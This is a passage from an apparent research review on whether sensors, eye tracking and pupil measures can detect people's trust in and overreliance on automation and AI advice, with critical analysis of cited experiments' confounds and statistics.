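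Screen brightness can confound a model based on pupil size in the same way. If the AI's wrong answers are longer or come with a chart, brightness changes along with correctness. Experimenters need to keep brightness constant, or at least measure how each participant's pupils respond to the same screens when no decision is involved.

Electrodes on the hand or head pick up movement, which can reveal a participant's decision because accepting an answer may take one click, while correcting it requires typing. A model that uses readings taken during the response predicts an action that has already begun. Rindfuss and colleagues excluded the movements participants made to set the trust slider. A study of overreliance would similarly have to stop each recording before the person starts to respond.

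People also get bored, relax and learn as a session goes on. If the AI's errors come mostly near the end, any signal that drifts with time will appear to detect them. Rindfuss and colleagues included the trial number among the predictors to account for drift, but this also allows the model to predict trust partly from how far the session has progressed. Presenting right and wrong outputs in random order is safer.

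The AI's accuracy is harder to separate from trust, because researchers often vary accuracy to change trust. People using a faulty system see more errors, make more corrections and perhaps lose more of a bonus, and any of these could affect their heartbeat. In the satellite experiment, participants used a different system on each of four days, and the systems were right either 67% or 84% of the time, so the system, the day and the exact placement of the electrodes all changed together. The researchers subtracted resting readings or divided by them, which reduces such differences, but the model's predictions may still have been based on differences between days and each day's typical level of trust.

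Factors other than trust can affect a physiological signal. *Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures* (2022) found that higher skin conductance went with higher trust. Participants played Tetris while the car drove, and the paper suggests that those with a reliable car may have been more aroused because they enjoyed the game more. It also cites a text chat experiment in which skin conductance was lower when trust was high and mental load was low. A detector trained on one of these tasks would therefore mistake high trust for low trust, and low for high, in the other.

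### From a signal to a state of mind

The opposite findings on skin conductance illustrate a general mistake that brain researchers call reverse inference. *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies* gives the example of the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain. Pictures of fearful faces reliably activate it, but learning, surprise and attention activate it too, so amygdala activity alone does not show that a person is afraid.

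A physiological reading is weaker evidence of a mental state the more often it occurs without that state. *Prediction and Explanation in a Postmodern World* recommends Bayes's theorem as a framework for reasoning from effect to cause in this way. Suppose a reader doubts 100 of 1,000 AI answers. A skin response follows 70% of the doubted answers and 30% of the others, perhaps because the reader is thinking about a deadline or a noisy colleague. That makes 70 responses with doubt and 270 without it, so only about one response in five indicates doubt.

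Flat readings matter more than responses for detecting overreliance, because a reader who misses an error may have felt no doubt. In this example, the reader had no doubt in 630 of the 660 flat readings, or 95%, but the reader also had no doubt about 90% of all the answers. Most answers that a reader doesn't doubt may also be correct.

Anyone who measures trust with a sensor and uses it to judge whether a person is about to make a mistake has to make two inferences, one from the signal to trust and another from trust to the mistake. *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data* describes similar chains of reasoning and gives the polygraph as an example of a technology built for them. A polygraph examiner reads arousal as a sign of stress and stress as a sign of lying, although an honest person may be nervous too.

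Researchers can avoid naming a mental state by training a detector directly on labelled decisions. If the detector can identify when new people accept the AI's errors, it works for that task whether the cause is trust, boredom or haste. However, Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues note that the meaning of physiological readings depends heavily on the task, so a detector that worked on medical images would need testing again before anyone used it on legal documents.

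### What the sensor adds to free information

Even if a detector works on new people, its accuracy may come from information that could be collected without the sensor. A computer can record how long a person looked at an answer before accepting it, what they clicked and how many seeded errors they missed in the past, all at almost no cost and without electrodes. Comparing a model that uses only these records with one that also uses the sensor would show whether the sensor improves detection.

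Buchner (2022), in *Multimodal Feature Selection to Unobtrusively Model Trust, Workload, and Situation Awareness*, made a comparison of this kind for stated trust. Participants in a simulated spacecraft docking chose between two voltage settings with the help of a gauge and an automatic recommendation. They filled in a trust questionnaire after each of 12 trials. Buchner predicted the answers of left-out participants from different sets of information and calculated Q² for each:

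| Information added | Heart, breathing and pupils | Response time and gaze | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Facts about the task | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Facts about the task and the person | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

Adding the bodily signals to a model that used only response time and gaze raised its prediction score from 0.12 to 0.21. Adding the signals did not help when the model also included information about the task and the person's age, sleep and attitude to automation (0.65 without the signals, 0.63 with them). The trust models used data from only 13 people, and Buchner chose among candidate models partly by this same score, so the scores are probably too high and small differences between them mean little.

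Response time alone predicted new people's trust slightly worse than guessing the average did (Q² of −0.02). Kintz, Banerjee and colleagues analysed the same experiment in *Estimation of Subjectively Reported Trust, Mental Workload, and Situation Awareness*. They also found that measures like response time were too weak alone but useful alongside facts about the task and the person. However, one of the task facts depended on whether the automatic recommendation was correct. An experimenter has that information, but a workplace detector would not, and if it did there would be little need to monitor the reviewer.

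The model in the satellite experiment used clicks, time spent on each screen and facts about the participants as well as sensor data, so the sensors' contribution can't be determined from its Q² of 0.64. The model kept 11 of the 16 measures of clicks and task conditions, compared with 35 of the 125 from EEG. Rindfuss and colleagues leave the question of how few sensors would be enough to future work, and concede that people are unlikely to wear all six at once in real operations.

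To test a sensor for overreliance fairly, a researcher would start with a model that uses response time, clicks and each person's record on earlier seeded errors. The model can use that record even for people whose data was left out of training, as long as the record predates the decisions being predicted. The researcher would then add the sensor data and compare the two models at the same number of false alarms. If the model without the sensor caught 20 of the 40 accepted errors in the example and the model with it caught 24, adding the sensor would catch four more errors, but the reviewer would have to wear it while reviewing all 1,000 outputs.

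## Eye movements of people who monitor automation

Since the 1950s, psychologists have recorded how people divide their gaze among instruments. In the early experiments, people watched a bank of dials, and researchers compared the number of looks at each dial with a standard from signal theory. If a needle's movement contains no frequency above W cycles per second, slightly more than 2W evenly spaced looks per second are enough to reconstruct it. A needle that swings back and forth at most once every ten seconds therefore needs a look about every five seconds. Later experiments showed that the needle's speed isn't the only influence, because people also look more at dials that stand out or take little effort to look at.

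Whether people look at an automated system also depends on how well they expect it to perform. Researchers reasoned that operators who trust a machine more would check it less often, so gaze could measure trust in place of a questionnaire.

### What researchers count

The most common measure is the share of time a person spends looking at one area, such as the panel of an automated system. An operator who looks at the panel six times in a minute, for two seconds each time, has a share of 12 ÷ 60, or 20%. An operator who looks once, for 12 seconds, has the same share but leaves the panel unwatched for the other 48 seconds. Researchers can distinguish the two operators by measuring the time between checks.

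Neither measure shows whether a person looked when it mattered. Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness*, give an example from the cockpit. An autothrottle sets an aircraft's engine power, but in a mode called HOLD it stops managing airspeed. To learn whether a pilot noticed the change to HOLD, a researcher has to check for a fixation on the mode display just after it happened.

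Researchers also count transitions, which are eye movements from one display to another. Frequent transitions between a machine's result and the raw data suggest that someone is comparing them. Mumaw and Billman warn against reading too much into such sequences, because researchers have validated only a few scan patterns, and only for a small set of readings on a pilot's main flight display.

### More trust, fewer looks

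Driving simulators are convenient for testing this because a driver who trusts the car can look at something else. In *Keep Your Scanners Peeled*, Hergeth and colleagues (2016) gave 35 people a visually demanding task to do while a simulated car drove itself. Participants who reported more trust monitored the automation less often, and monitoring also fell as trust rose over the session. Hergeth and colleagues concluded that, with further refinement, researchers might be able to infer a driver's trust from gaze.

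*Gaze behaviour and electrodermal activity* reports the same pattern in another driving experiment. The more people trusted the car, the less they watched the road and the more they focused on a side task. These are nearly the same finding, because people can't watch the road while looking at the side task.

The side task also offers an explanation that doesn't involve trust. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) says that complacency appears when people do several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. A driver absorbed in the side task may neglect the road regardless of how much they trust the car. On real roads, cars with Level 2 automation steer and control their own speed while the driver must keep watching. *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* summarises evidence that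 drivers who use such systems with their hands off the wheel look less at the centre of the road and at safety-critical areas.

Researchers can also vary the automation's reliability and measure whether people's gaze changes. In one simulation of unmanned aircraft, people searched six video feeds for targets with onboard automation that was either 95% or 50% reliable. They looked at the less reliable automation more often and for longer. Telling people in advance how reliable it was also changed how they searched, including how far their eyes jumped between fixations. But automation that is 50% reliable leaves people with much more of the searching to do, so they would have to look more even if their trust, as measured by a questionnaire, did not change.

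*Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019) reports an experiment with smaller differences in reliability. In it, 96 people monitored displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. They spread their attention about equally across the displays, and reliability made little difference to how well they detected failures. The least reliable display failed six times as often as the most reliable one, so it might have needed more attention than it got, even if the same amount was ample for the most reliable display.

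The type of failure mattered more. Participants overlooked about 2.5 times as many misses (events that the automation failed to flag) as false alarms. Unlike a false alarm, a miss puts nothing on the screen to attract attention. A fact invented by an AI assistant is somewhere in between, because it appears on the screen but nothing marks it as wrong.

### Which kind of trust gaze follows

Kohn and colleagues, following Lee and See, list three reasons people may trust a machine, namely performance (how well it is working), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). A researcher who asks only "how much do you trust it?" does not separate these reasons.

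In *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention*, Sato, Inman and colleagues (2023) combined three experiments to test which kinds of trust in automation are related to gaze. People who trusted the system's performance more looked less often at the monitoring task it handled. Sato and colleagues found no such relationship for trust in the system's process or purpose.

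Looking at a monitoring panel shows whether the system is working at the moment, which is a matter of performance, but reveals little about the algorithm or the designers' intentions. Another possible explanation is that trust in process and purpose barely changes during a short experiment, which would leave it little chance to correlate with anything. When people in a similar laboratory task used an unfamiliar alarm system for the first time, changes in workload and perceived risk reliably affected only their performance-based trust. Three experiments are also too few to rule out a weak relationship.

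Gaze is an incomplete measure of trust. Someone may trust an assistant because its explanations sound sensible, which is closer to trust in its process, and the meta-analysis gives no reason to expect that person to look less often.

### When skipping a check is reasonable

Even a perfect correlation between trust and looking would not show whether people were looking too little. Moray and Inagaki argued in 2000 that researchers must work out how often an ideal operator would have checked before they can call a real operator complacent. They called checking at the ideal rate "eutactic". A missed fault does not by itself prove complacency, because an ideal operator with several things to watch will sometimes be looking elsewhere when one of them fails.

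Suppose a check takes one minute and finds any fault in an output, and an undetected fault wastes 30 minutes. If p is the share of outputs with a fault, skipping the check wastes an average of 30 × p minutes per output.

| Fault rate | Average cost of skipping | Cost of checking | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.6 minutes | 1 minute | Skip |
| 5% | 1.5 minutes | 1 minute | Check |

Checking and skipping the check have the same expected loss when the fault rate, p, is 1 ÷ 30, or about 3.3%. An operator who skips the check is therefore reasonable at a fault rate of 2% and careless at 5%, but an eye tracker would record no look at the evidence in either case.

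The break-even fault rate is higher if checks can miss faults. If a check has probability q of revealing a fault that is present, it is worth making only when 30 × p × q is more than 1. If people notice half the faults they look at, q is 0.5 and the break-even rate doubles to about 6.7%. Skipping a check then has the lower expected loss even at a fault rate of 5%, although making faults easier to notice might be the better remedy.

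Whether it is reasonable to skip a check also depends on whose time counts. Suppose a missed fault takes up 30 minutes, of which the operator loses 10 and colleagues lose the rest. At a fault rate of 5%, an operator who skips the check saves one minute and loses half a minute on average. An employer who counts all 30 minutes would put the average loss at a minute and a half and call skipping careless. Similarly, the person who used Copilot for the police file bore little of the harm when supporters were banned from a match.

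Bagheri and Jamieson's *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated, and how far participants in earlier experiments fell short of it. Participants whose automation was constantly and highly reliable monitored less efficiently than the others, which seems to fit complacency, but they became more efficient with experience. Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that complacency did not explain these participants' poor overall performance, because it should have made their monitoring worse over time.

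In the model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. That conflicts with the one-minute example, where the best strategy depends on the fault rate. The result probably depends on how the simulation worked and which losses it counted, so it can't safely be applied to people who review AI output. Complacency is hard to judge with an AI assistant because the failure rate changes from question to question, and an employer may not know the rate for a given kind of question.

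One way around the problem is to specify the evidence that each decision requires. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) did this in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, using a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When something broke, an automated aid proposed a diagnosis. The researchers had worked out which readings a person needed to confirm each diagnosis. The simplest faults required two readings, and harder ones required three or four. The hardest required two readings and two test interventions in the system.

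The participants looked at fewer readings as the session went on, but they dropped only those that were useful but unnecessary. They continued to open about 93.5% of the necessary ones, so a simple count of readings would have wrongly suggested growing complacency. They were also more thorough when checking took less effort, completing 97.6% of the required steps for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the hardest.

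### Opening the evidence and missing it

Manzey and colleagues then tested how people responded when the aid was wrong. In their first experiment, 42 engineering students used one of three versions of the aid, after training on the system and being explicitly warned to check the aid's diagnoses. The aid correctly diagnosed 18 faults in a row, then gave a false diagnosis, which 18 of the 42 students (43%) followed. In a comparison group of 14 who worked without the aid, only one got the same fault wrong.

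Of the 18 students who followed the false diagnosis, 11 (61%) had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong, so a failure to check does not explain most of these cases. The share of necessary readings that students opened did not differ significantly between those who followed the diagnosis and those who rejected it.

But students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, presumably because the numbers contradicted the aid. Those who missed it spent the same time per reading as usual. Manzey and colleagues suspected that these students had kept checking out of routine without taking in what they saw.

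In a second experiment with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the false diagnosis, and asked what the readings had been. Eleven students accepted the diagnosis, six of them without opening all the evidence. Of the five who had opened it all, four could not report it correctly. Three of those four remembered a nitrogen flow as normal, as the false diagnosis implied, when it had been much too low. Only four of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis had similar trouble remembering.

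Across the two experiments, 16 of the 29 people who followed a false diagnosis (55%) had opened all the evidence against it. An alarm for unopened evidence could have flagged at most the other 13.

These numbers are small, and the memory test results have another possible explanation. The students may have read the nitrogen flow correctly, accepted the diagnosis anyway and then misremembered the flow as a number that fitted their decision. Asking them straight away makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. The students were well trained, so it is unlikely that they misunderstood the readings.

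A more serious limitation is that Manzey and colleagues used no eye tracker. Each reading was hidden until the student clicked on it, and then stayed visible for ten seconds. A student could click out of habit and look elsewhere. If that happened, eye tracking would have revealed a failure to look at the reading that was not visible in the click log.

Eye tracking could have detected more of the errors in earlier experiments with the same kind of task. Manzey and colleagues report that between 21% and 75% of participants in those experiments followed a false diagnosis, and that most of those who did had not fully verified it. The share of errors that follow a complete check therefore varies considerably between experiments, and nobody has established why.

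### Trust recovers while checking continues

The second experiment also undermines the use of checking as a measure of trust. One group received a false diagnosis at the very start, and their trust in the aid dropped sharply, then recovered slowly as the aid got the next 20 faults right. Their checking did not fall over the same period, as it should have if people check less as they trust more. They opened 97.4% of the necessary readings on average, compared with 92.0% in a group that had seen no failure, and the gap lasted throughout the session.

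Seeing the aid fail early also seems to have made students less likely to follow its mistakes. At the end, 4.5% of those who had already seen it fail followed the false diagnosis, compared with 20.4% of those who hadn't. An observer who inferred these students' trust from their checking would have missed that their trust had recovered, but would have been roughly right about their behaviour.

People who experience automation failures in training may learn to monitor only the function that failed more carefully. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 participants, letting some experience faults that the system failed to announce and only telling the others that failures might happen. Those who had experienced missed alarms later monitored the alarm function better, but they were no better at checking the system's diagnoses and followed false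 ones just as readily. Eye tracking that showed someone was vigilant about one function would therefore not reliably indicate how they treated another.

### Eyes on the hazard

Eye-tracking studies show that people can look at the relevant information and still make errors. Manzey and colleagues cite a 2007 experiment by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens in which pilots in a simulator looked at the display showing the automation's mode but still made errors about the mode.

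In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) asked 106 drivers to supervise highly reliable automated cars on a test track. After 30 minutes, the car in front moved out of the lane to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag. Although reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object. Explaining the system's limits beforehand didn't prevent this. Victor and colleagues attributed the crashes to the drivers' expectations, which kept them from understanding that they had to act even though they saw the object.

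These drivers probably perceived the stationary car they were staring at and may have been waiting for the automation to brake, whereas the students in the capsule experiment may have glanced at the nitrogen reading without registering the number. An eye tracker would record a look at the right place in both cases.

The timing of eye movements doesn't necessarily help detect overreliance. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* compared people driving a simulator themselves with people supervising its automation. In all three events where a hazard materialised, those supervising made their first relevant manoeuvre later and had less time left before a collision. When they first looked was much less informative. Automation had only one reported effect on it, in an event with a pedestrian who never became a hazard. The paper treats that result as a possible fluke, since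 drivers usually looked before the two versions of the scene had begun to differ.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Mumaw and Billman point out that an operator may know something without having looked directly at it. For example, a pilot can hear a reading from a colleague or notice a change in peripheral vision. Mumaw and Billman recommend combining gaze with other evidence, such as what operators report or how they use the controls.

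### Which failures leave a trace

The 11 people who followed the false diagnosis in Manzey and colleagues' second experiment illustrate the difficulty of detecting overreliance from gaze. The right-hand column assumes that they looked at the readings they opened.

| How the person came to follow the false diagnosis | People | What an eye tracker would record |
|---|---|---|
| Did not open all the necessary evidence | 6 | Missing looks |
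| Opened it all but could not report it correctly | 4 | An apparently complete check |
| Opened it all, reported it correctly and followed the aid anyway | 1 | An apparently complete check |

Eye tracking can reveal overreliance when a person accepts an output without looking at the evidence, provided that someone has worked out what evidence the decision needs and where it appears on the screen. Flagging everyone who fails to look at some of the evidence would still produce many false alarms. Almost all the students who had never seen the aid fail neglected some checking, but only a minority of them then accepted the false diagnosis.

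Looking time might help with the people who open everything. In the first capsule experiment, slowing down was a sign that a student had noticed the contradiction, but students who missed it looked at the readings for as long as they did when the aid was right. A detector without information about whether the output is correct therefore can't distinguish routine checks of good answers from routine checks of bad ones. An experimenter who seeds an error has that information, but the person's decision already shows whether they caught the error.

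If the person who searched Copilot on behalf of the police had looked down a list of past fixtures without noticing that the match was missing, a recording of their eye movements would have looked like a proper check.

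## Eye movements and pupils of people who take AI advice

A pilot who looks at an autothrottle display is checking the automation, but someone who looks at an AI assistant's answer may be checking it, copying it, or using it to check their own work. Findings about people who monitor machines may therefore not apply to people who take advice from them, and only a few researchers have tracked the eyes of people taking advice.

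### Looking at a suggestion and agreeing with it

Cao and Huang (2022), in *Understanding User Reliance on AI in Assisted Decision-Making*, tested whether people who rely more on an AI's suggestion spend longer looking at it. They had reason to expect this because people tend to look longer at the option they end up choosing, and looking at an option may make them like it more.

Participants saw a picture of a structure built from 15 coloured cubes and coloured in a four-by-four grid to show how it would look from above or from below. Once they had filled in four squares, the AI's answer appeared on a second grid. Each person did ten puzzles without feedback on their accuracy. In practice rounds without the AI, people got 99% of the squares right for the view from above but only 49% for the view from below.

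Each participant worked with one of three versions of the AI, chosen at random. Of the 42 participants, 35 gave usable recordings, which left 347 trials to analyse.

| Version of the AI | Squares the AI got right | Squares where the person's final answer matched the AI's | Stated trust (1 to 7) | Share of looking time spent on the suggestion late in the puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 98% | 6.2 | 18% |
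| One small error in four of the ten puzzles | 97.5% | 90% | 4.3 | 18% |
| Several errors in every puzzle | 49% | 55% | 2.3 | 14% |

The share of time people spent looking at the suggestion correlated 0.19 with how closely their final answer matched it, for both easy and hard puzzles. This accounts for less than 4% of the variance, though Cao and Huang call the correlation strong. Looking time correlated more strongly with people's own ratings of how much they had relied on the AI (0.30 for easy puzzles and 0.37 for hard ones), but had no significant correlation with stated trust (0.07 and 0.04).

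Even the correlation of 0.19 is less certain than its p-value of about 0.01 suggests, because the calculation treats about five puzzles from each person as if they came from five different people. It also pools the three versions of the AI. People with the worst version looked at it slightly less, and that version was wrong on many more squares, so they could match it there only by getting those squares wrong. These differences between versions would produce some correlation even if how much a person looked at the AI were unrelated to how much they relied on it.

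People looked at the suggestion more when the puzzle was hard (17% of the time, against 13% for easy ones). Looking time hardly changed with the quality of the AI (no significant difference, p = 0.487), even though trust fell by almost four points on a seven-point scale between the best version and the worst.

The participants' accounts help explain this. Of the 24 who mentioned the AI when describing their strategy, 18 said they had finished the puzzle themselves and then compared answers. Others took the orientation of the structure from a faulty suggestion but chose the colours themselves. Both are sensible ways to use an unreliable assistant, and they require looking at its suggestions.

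### Agreement with an accurate AI

A person who ignored the AI and solved every puzzle correctly would agree with the three versions on 100%, 97.5% and 49% of the squares. The participants came close to these figures, so most of the difference in agreement between the groups reflects the AI's accuracy. The 14 people with the perfect version could not accept a wrong answer, however long they looked at the suggestion. Some may have copied it without checking, which is also overreliance, but their agreement would be just as high if they had worked out the answer themselves.

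The averages put rough limits on how often the group with the worst version accepted the AI's errors. They matched the AI on 55% of squares, but it was right on only 49%, so they must have given the same wrong answer as the AI on at least 6% of squares. The figure can't be higher than 16%, because they got 16% of squares wrong altogether. Since the AI was wrong on 51% of squares, people gave the same wrong answer on between 11% and 32% of the squares it got wrong. Some of these matches may be coincidences. The correlation between looking and overall agreement doesn't show whether people looked at the suggestion any differently before they accepted an error.

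### Predicting reliance halfway through a puzzle

A warning has to come before the person commits to an answer. In *Eyes are the Windows to AI Reliance*, Cao, Ke and colleagues (2023) used the same recordings to see how early they could predict reliance. They trained models on each person's familiarity with AI and their gaze and clicks up to a given point in the puzzle, then tested the models on 90 trials from nine people left out of the training data. They concluded that the models could reliably predict final agreement and final looking time from the halfway point.

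For agreement, the model's average squared error on new people was 0.061 at the start of the puzzle, 0.049 when 40% of the time had passed and 0.031 at halfway. Judging by the spread of scores in the original experiment, always guessing the average would give an error of about 0.058. The model was therefore no better than guessing the average at the start, but by halfway its error was nearly 50% lower.

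Much of the improvement probably came from the clicks. At the halfway point, the researchers added a predictor that measured how closely the person's unfinished answer already matched the suggestion. It was by far the strongest predictor in the model, and calculating it doesn't require an eye tracker. It also partly measures whether the AI is right, because someone who has filled in the correct squares will match an accurate suggestion. Frequent shifts of gaze towards the suggestion still added some information (p = 0.006).

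Two choices make the results look better than they would be in practice. The models included a fraction of the total time the person spent on the puzzle, which a system can't calculate until the person has finished. The researchers also selected the predictors using all the trials, including those they later used to test the models.

The prediction of looking time is even less informative, since it uses gaze to predict gaze. Time that a person spends looking at the suggestion in the first half of a puzzle counts towards the total for the whole puzzle, and someone whose eyes have often moved to the suggestion has spent time there. The squared error of 0.003 corresponds to a typical miss of about five percentage points, which is large when the average share of looking time is about 15%. The result shows that people's looking habits are fairly steady within a puzzle.

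Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their models predict reliance in general, and that a person may study a suggestion because they distrust it. In 34 of the 107 trials with the worst version of the AI, the final answer was less accurate than either the person's early squares or the AI's suggestion. Researchers could use these data to test for overreliance more closely, by checking whether gaze in those trials differed from gaze in the other 73.

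### Right and wrong advice about the same claims

Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Eyes Can't Always Tell*, deliberately gave participants some wrong advice and tested their models on people left out of the training data. Each of the 54 participants judged 12 factual claims as true or false, with relevant evidence on the screen. Four claims came with no advice, four with correct AI advice and four with incorrect AI advice. The researchers wrote both correct and incorrect advice for every claim and matched the two in length and format.

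| | No advice | Correct advice | Incorrect advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental load (1 to 7) | 3.56 | 3.18 | 3.38 |
| Confidence in the decision (1 to 7) | 5.22 | 5.93 | 5.79 |
| Decisions that were right | 78% | 77% | 82% |
| Decisions that matched the advice | – | 77% | 18% |

People felt more confident with advice than without it, whether the advice was right or wrong. They reported less mental load with correct advice than with wrong advice or none. The differences in the share of right decisions were not statistically significant, and someone who ignored the advice completely would have made much the same decisions.

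People also made fewer fixations on the evidence when they received correct advice than when they received none. When the advice was wrong, they looked at the evidence more than when it was right, moved their eyes around the advice more, and took longest to turn to the panel where they rated their decision.

People rejected the wrong advice 82% of the time, so the averages mostly describe people who made the right decision. As in the space-capsule experiment by Manzey and colleagues, extra looking may be a sign that someone has already noticed the problem, so these results don't establish that gaze reveals wrong advice.

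The set-up may also have made participants unusually careful. After each piece of advice, the researchers asked them whether they thought it was correct, which gave anyone who expected the question a reason to check.

### A model that always predicts a right decision

Sun and colleagues trained seven kinds of model to predict from gaze and pupil size whether a decision would be right. They concluded that eye tracking carries "robust information about whether a decision is correct". On trials with wrong advice, this directly tests whether the models can detect accepted errors, because a wrong answer to a true-or-false question means the person followed the advice.

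The table below gives the results for those trials, with an extra row for a rule that ignores the eye tracker and always predicts a correct decision. F1 combines the share of predicted correct decisions that were actually correct with the share of correct decisions that the model predicted. For the fixed rule, these shares are 0.82 and 1, so F1 is (2 × 0.82 × 1) ÷ (0.82 + 1), or 0.90.

| Model, using eye tracking only | Accuracy | F1 | AUC |
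|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict a right decision | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Logistic regression | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Support vector machine | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| Random forest | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| Extra trees | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| AdaBoost | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| XGBoost | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Neural network | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.48 |

Most of the models match the fixed rule almost exactly, which suggests that they nearly always predicted a right decision. The AUC is more informative because it does not depend on how common right decisions are. Three of the seven models had an AUC below 0.5, and the best reached 0.61. In the earlier workplace example, a detector with an AUC of 0.60 raised about 15 false alarms for each correct one.

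The best score, an AUC of 0.61, is also uncertain. The 54 people each received four pieces of wrong advice, so there were at most 216 decisions to predict, of which about 39 were wrong. With so few cases, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 0.7, and it does not account for this model having been picked as the best of seven.

Many of those 39 decisions may not have involved the AI, since people were wrong 22% of the time when they had no advice. The researchers did not ask for an answer before showing the advice, so nobody can tell who would have made the same mistake alone. The experiment contained little overreliance for a model to detect. The low AUCs are therefore weak evidence that gaze can't reveal overreliance, but they don't support the claim that it can.

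### Models that know the condition and the user

Sun and colleagues argue that a model should account for the kind of advice a person has received. Advice changes how people read, so a short look at the evidence might mean something different when advice is on the screen. This is plausible, and the differences in gaze between their three conditions support it.

However, their attempt to use the idea didn't improve predictions. They trained a separate model for each condition and tested it on trials from that condition. For predicting right decisions from eye tracking, this approach gave a lower AUC than a single model trained on all the data, with all seven methods. Across load, confidence and right decisions, it gave a lower AUC in 20 of 21 comparisons. Each separate model was trained on only a third of the trials, so the approach might do better with more data.

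The case for including facts about the user is stronger, at least for predicting how people feel. Before the experiment, participants reported their age, gender, education, experience with AI and general trust in technology. The best AUC for predicting high mental load in new people was 0.69 from eye tracking, 0.68 from these facts, and 0.79 from both together.

Across all conditions, the best AUC for predicting correct decisions was 0.62 from eye tracking, 0.64 from answers to a short questionnaire and 0.66 from both. The questionnaire was about as useful as the eye tracker. In the trials with wrong advice, adding the questionnaire answers to the eye-tracking data lowered the best AUC from 0.61 to 0.58.

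Another obstacle is that a deployed assistant can record whether it has given advice and in what form, but not whether the advice is wrong. Sun and colleagues list correctness among the observable features that a model might use, but it is observable only in an experiment. At best, a deployed assistant could use an estimate of how likely the advice is to be wrong.

### Following wrong instructions through a headset

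Wrong advice did more damage in an augmented reality experiment, in which a headset overlaid text and images on the wearer's surroundings. For *Investigating Trust in AI and Overreliance on AI-Generated Guidance*, a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, Rejc (2026) had 18 people operate a laboratory machine that mixed coloured water using pumps and vessels. The headset showed a manual that was always correct and a chat window where an assistant based on a large language model gave instructions.

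In the first of three tasks, the assistant gave wrong instructions for three of the 16 steps. The relevant page of the manual appeared beside the chat window, so participants could have caught each error by comparing the two. Eleven of the 18 participants followed at least one wrong instruction, and four followed all three. Altogether, the group followed 21 of the 54 wrong instructions (39%).

There was therefore more overreliance to detect, but the eye tracker did not detect it. The number of wrong instructions a person followed had almost no correlation with how long they looked at the manual (−0.10) or the chat window (−0.13). People who followed at least one wrong instruction spent longer on the correct manual than the others did, averaging 333 seconds against 289, but the difference was not significant.

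With 18 people, the estimates are very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation with time spent looking at the manual runs from roughly −0.54 to 0.39, so the study could have missed a moderately strong relationship. Total looking time is also a crude measure, because a person might read the manual for five minutes and still not look at the right page between receiving a wrong instruction and acting on it. Some participants may have looked at the right page and followed the assistant anyway, which Rejc also counted as overreliance.

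Gaze did follow stated trust to some extent. Across the three tasks, people who said they trusted the AI more looked longer at the chat window (0.33) and less at the manual (−0.33). However, the calculation treats three readings from each person as independent. The link with the chat window was also strongest in the third task (0.57), when the assistant made no mistakes. Rejc found no significant relationship between gaze and trust in a companion study of 36 people, 18 of whom had an assistant that was accurate throughout.

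A trust questionnaire did much better than the eye tracker, correlating 0.59 with the number of wrong instructions followed. But participants filled it in after the task, when those who had spotted the errors had a reason to trust the assistant less. Before the task, people who later followed a wrong instruction trusted the AI about as much as those who didn't (3.14 against 2.98 on a five-point scale). Afterwards the averages were 2.92 and 2.17. The later scores probably reflected who had noticed the errors, and nobody could have used them to predict overreliance in advance.

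### Why more gaze can mean distrust or reliance

In the monitoring experiments, people who trusted a machine more looked at it less, but the opposite was true for the AI in the headset experiment.

Rejc attributes the reversal to the machine's purpose. For an operator who supervises an automated system, looking at its panel is a form of checking. The chat window in the headset instead gave people instructions for an unfamiliar job, so they had to read it to follow the assistant and look elsewhere to check the advice.

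| Situation | Where the person looks | What more looking usually suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Supervising an automated system | The system's panel | Checking, and so less trust |
| Taking advice from an AI | The advice | Use of the advice |
| Taking advice from an AI | The manual, picture or source | Checking, and so less reliance |

The middle row of the table is the least dependable. Three people could each spend 20 seconds looking at the same wrong answer to a cube puzzle. One copies it, another compares it with a finished answer and changes nothing, and the third suspects a mistake and finds it. Only the first has overrelied. Total looking time would not separate them, but the order of their eye movements might, since a suspicious person would probably keep returning to the picture of the cubes.

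Whether people look at the evidence is easier to interpret. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) describes a factory inspection experiment in which 30 people searched moulds for faults with the help of an AI. One version of the AI only indicated that there was a fault, and another also highlighted the fault's predicted location. When the highlight was in the wrong place, people spent 1.6 seconds searching the rest of the mould, compared with 2.6 seconds when there was no highlight. They looked at the real fault in 54% of trials with a wrong highlight and 84% of trials with a correct one.

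The eye-tracking data here suggest that AI advice may lead to overreliance by drawing attention away from the evidence against it. Most participants still made justified decisions in most trials, so failing to look at that evidence did not always lead to a mistake. The experimenters could detect this failure only because they knew where the real fault was, and an inspection system with that information would have highlighted the right place.

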